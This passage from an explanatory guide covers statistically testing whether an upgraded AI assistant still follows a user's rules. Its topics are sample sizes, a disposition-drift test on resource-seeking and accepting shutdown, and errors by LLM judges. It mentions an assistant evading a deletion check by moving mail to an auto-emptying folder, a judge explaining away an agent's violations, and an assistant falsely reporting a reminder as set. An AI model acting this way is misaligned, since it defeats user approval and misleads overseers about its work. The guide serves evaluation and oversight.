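The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the compliance rates of 93.8% and 97.1% that Kang and colleagues measured for GLM and Gemma, the required sample is 2.8² × 0.0863 / 0.00109, or about 620 runs per model. They had 480 per model, which would give about a 70% chance of detecting that difference if the runs were independent.

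Repeated runs of the same situation aren't independent. Suppose a tester runs ten situations ten times each, and the assistant always does the same thing in a given situation. The 100 runs then provide only ten pieces of evidence, and ten clean results are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%. Real models vary more than that, so the 100 runs are worth somewhere between ten and 100 independent ones. Writing new situations is still better than repeating old ones.

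A test can also end without a clear answer, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the pass mark is 85% and the successor does the right thing in 90% of runs. After 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 83%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200 runs at the same rate, it starts just above 85%, and the successor passes.

Bhardwaj estimates that complex runs with the best models cost $5 to $15 each, so 50 situations with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simpler runs can cost far less, and the 7,605 runs in the paper's experiments cost $227 in total. Checking the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as there was enough reduced the number of runs by 78%. For the mail rule, the tester can stop at the first violation.

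### A quick check with 20 questions

Goyal and Ray tested whether asking a small set of questions right after an upgrade could detect problems. They used 20 of the 160 questions about each history to predict accuracy on the other 140. The predictions followed the full results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, but were off by an average of 9 to 10 points for new histories and new pairs of models. For a new memory format, the average error was 12 points, and the predictions were 3 points too high on average.

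An error of 10 points is nearly as large as the 13.3 points Qwen lost when it read Llama's notes. Goyal and Ray therefore recommend the check for ranking possible replacements or blocking an obviously bad one, but not for final approval. They also recommend calibrating it separately for each memory format.

For Hanna's provider, 20 questions about stored facts would be a quick first test of retention, but they wouldn't test compliance. Even if the assistant handled 20 mailbox situations without a violation, its true violation rate could still be 14%.

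### Measuring a change in disposition

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes a more precise test of whether a model's general tendencies have changed. The test has 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six phrasings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. Another model sorts the answers, and the result is the share that are acceptable.

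Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about resources, the runs typically differed by about 3 points. The difference looked statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate.

The null test also helps establish the *resolution*, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. On the same questions, the resolution was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Adding more phrasings of each question helps less, because answers to the same question tend to agree. In some comparisons, this agreement tripled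 the variance. A tripling would raise the number of runs needed to compare GLM and Gemma from 620 to about 1,900.

To check that the test detects real changes, Kaplan trained models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers. When three quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen's score on the resource questions fell by 30.4 points without reasoning, but by only 1.2 points, well within the noise, when it reasoned for a few hundred tokens. A product may shorten or skip reasoning to save time, so a provider should test a successor with and without it.

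The average was also misleading in an earlier, smaller run. The average score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from noise, but the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan tested two small models and changed them deliberately, so the results don't show how much an ordinary upgrade changes a model. The questions also concern general behaviour, not one person's rules. A provider could adapt the method by using 30 mailbox situations, each phrased six ways. A test that could detect changes of 3 points would be good enough for metric units but too coarse for the mail rule.

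### When the automated judge is wrong

Large tests need automatic grading, and many use a language model as the judge. Ye and colleagues gave such a judge the full conversation, every tool call and the code of their own grading program. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found, sometimes because it explained away what the agent had done. Server logs didn't help it find any of the 12. If a judge that catches 15 of 27 violations finds none in 100 runs, the upper limit on the true rate is about 5%, compared with 3% for a judge that catches every violation.

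For the mail rule, a simple program can search the log for any email deleted or sent without Hanna's prior approval. But it catches only what its rules describe. The eight fixed rules in *trajectory-judge* (2026) missed every case in which the agent skipped a required step by using the wrong tool, because none covered the order of steps. A rule added later caught all 50 of these cases, but also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed. A check for deletions could likewise miss an assistant that moves Hanna's mail to a folder that automatically empties after 30 days.

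A judge may also record a problem without anyone acting on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a working assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand and asks for confirmation before placing them. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic check that could block a release flagged none. That check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed conditions, and didn't use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described 114 problems with confirmations or cart contents, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no category for broken confirmations. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order, and the judge filed that problem under brand voice too. A form for grading Hanna's assistant would need separate entries for approval and for allergies.

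Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with a small set of human ones. If the judge flags a share *t* of the real failures and a share *f* of the acceptable runs, and the true failure rate is *R*, then it flags

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *R*

of all runs. Suppose *t* is 80% and *f* is 2%. If the successor's answers are too long 10% of the time, the judge flags 9.8% of them, and if they are too long 20% of the time, it flags 17.6%. That difference is easy to see. For the mail rule, the judge would flag 2.0% of runs if there were no violations and 2.8% if the true rate were 1%. Even in the second case, about 70% of its alarms would be false. Feng and colleagues also make the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in *t* and *f*.

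Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge grades a model before and after a change. That is reasonable for two versions of one model but less certain for models from different companies, whose writing styles differ. Kang and colleagues say they couldn't rule out that their judge treated some models differently.

### Deciding about Hanna's successor

The results in this table are invented, and each test run uses a different situation.

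| Item | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail rule | No violations in 300 runs | 0 | Pass, with approval required by the software |
| Nut allergy | No nuts in 300 suggested dishes | 2 | Fail |
| Metric units | At least 90% of answers | 94 of 100 | Inconclusive |
| Short answers | Average under 100 words | 93 words | Pass |
| Friday reminder | Arrives on two Fridays | Arrived twice | Pass |

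The successor isn't ready, because a dish with nuts could put Hanna in hospital. The provider could move the allergy from the memory store to her standing instructions and test again. The new test should use new situations, since a repair may work only on the cases that prompted it. The test for metric units needs more runs, because 94 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 88%. If the rate stayed at 94%, 300 runs would be enough to pass.

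Hanna can't do 300 runs by hand. She could try ten situations in a test mailbox, and a single unapproved deletion would be a good reason to reject the successor or deny it access to her mail. Ten runs without an unapproved deletion would be too few to rely on, so she should still use software that blocks deletions until she approves them.

### From symptom to repair

If the successor breaks a rule, the tester can put the rule right before the request and try again. If the violations stop, the rule probably didn't reach the model, or was too far back in the text. If they continue, the problem is how the model responds to the rule, and improving the memory won't help.

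| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is missing from memory | The writer left it out | Restore it from the original chat, or have the user write it again |
| The rule is in memory, but the model doesn't receive it | The search missed it, perhaps in a half-updated index | Rebuild the index, or move the rule to the standing instructions |
| The assistant follows the rule at first and breaks it later in a long session | A summary dropped it | Keep rules in a separate list outside the summary |
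| The assistant breaks the rule just after receiving it | The model doesn't comply reliably | Block the action in software, or reject the successor |
| The assistant follows a preference that the user has changed | The old entry is still active | Delete the old entry |
| The assistant acts on permission the user never gave | Memory holds a suggestion as if it were a decision | Ask the user, and label who said what |
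| The assistant says a reminder is set, but none arrives | The scheduled task didn't transfer | Create the task again |
| A trained habit fades after the base model changes | The adapter no longer fits | Retrain it, or use the old model as a teacher |
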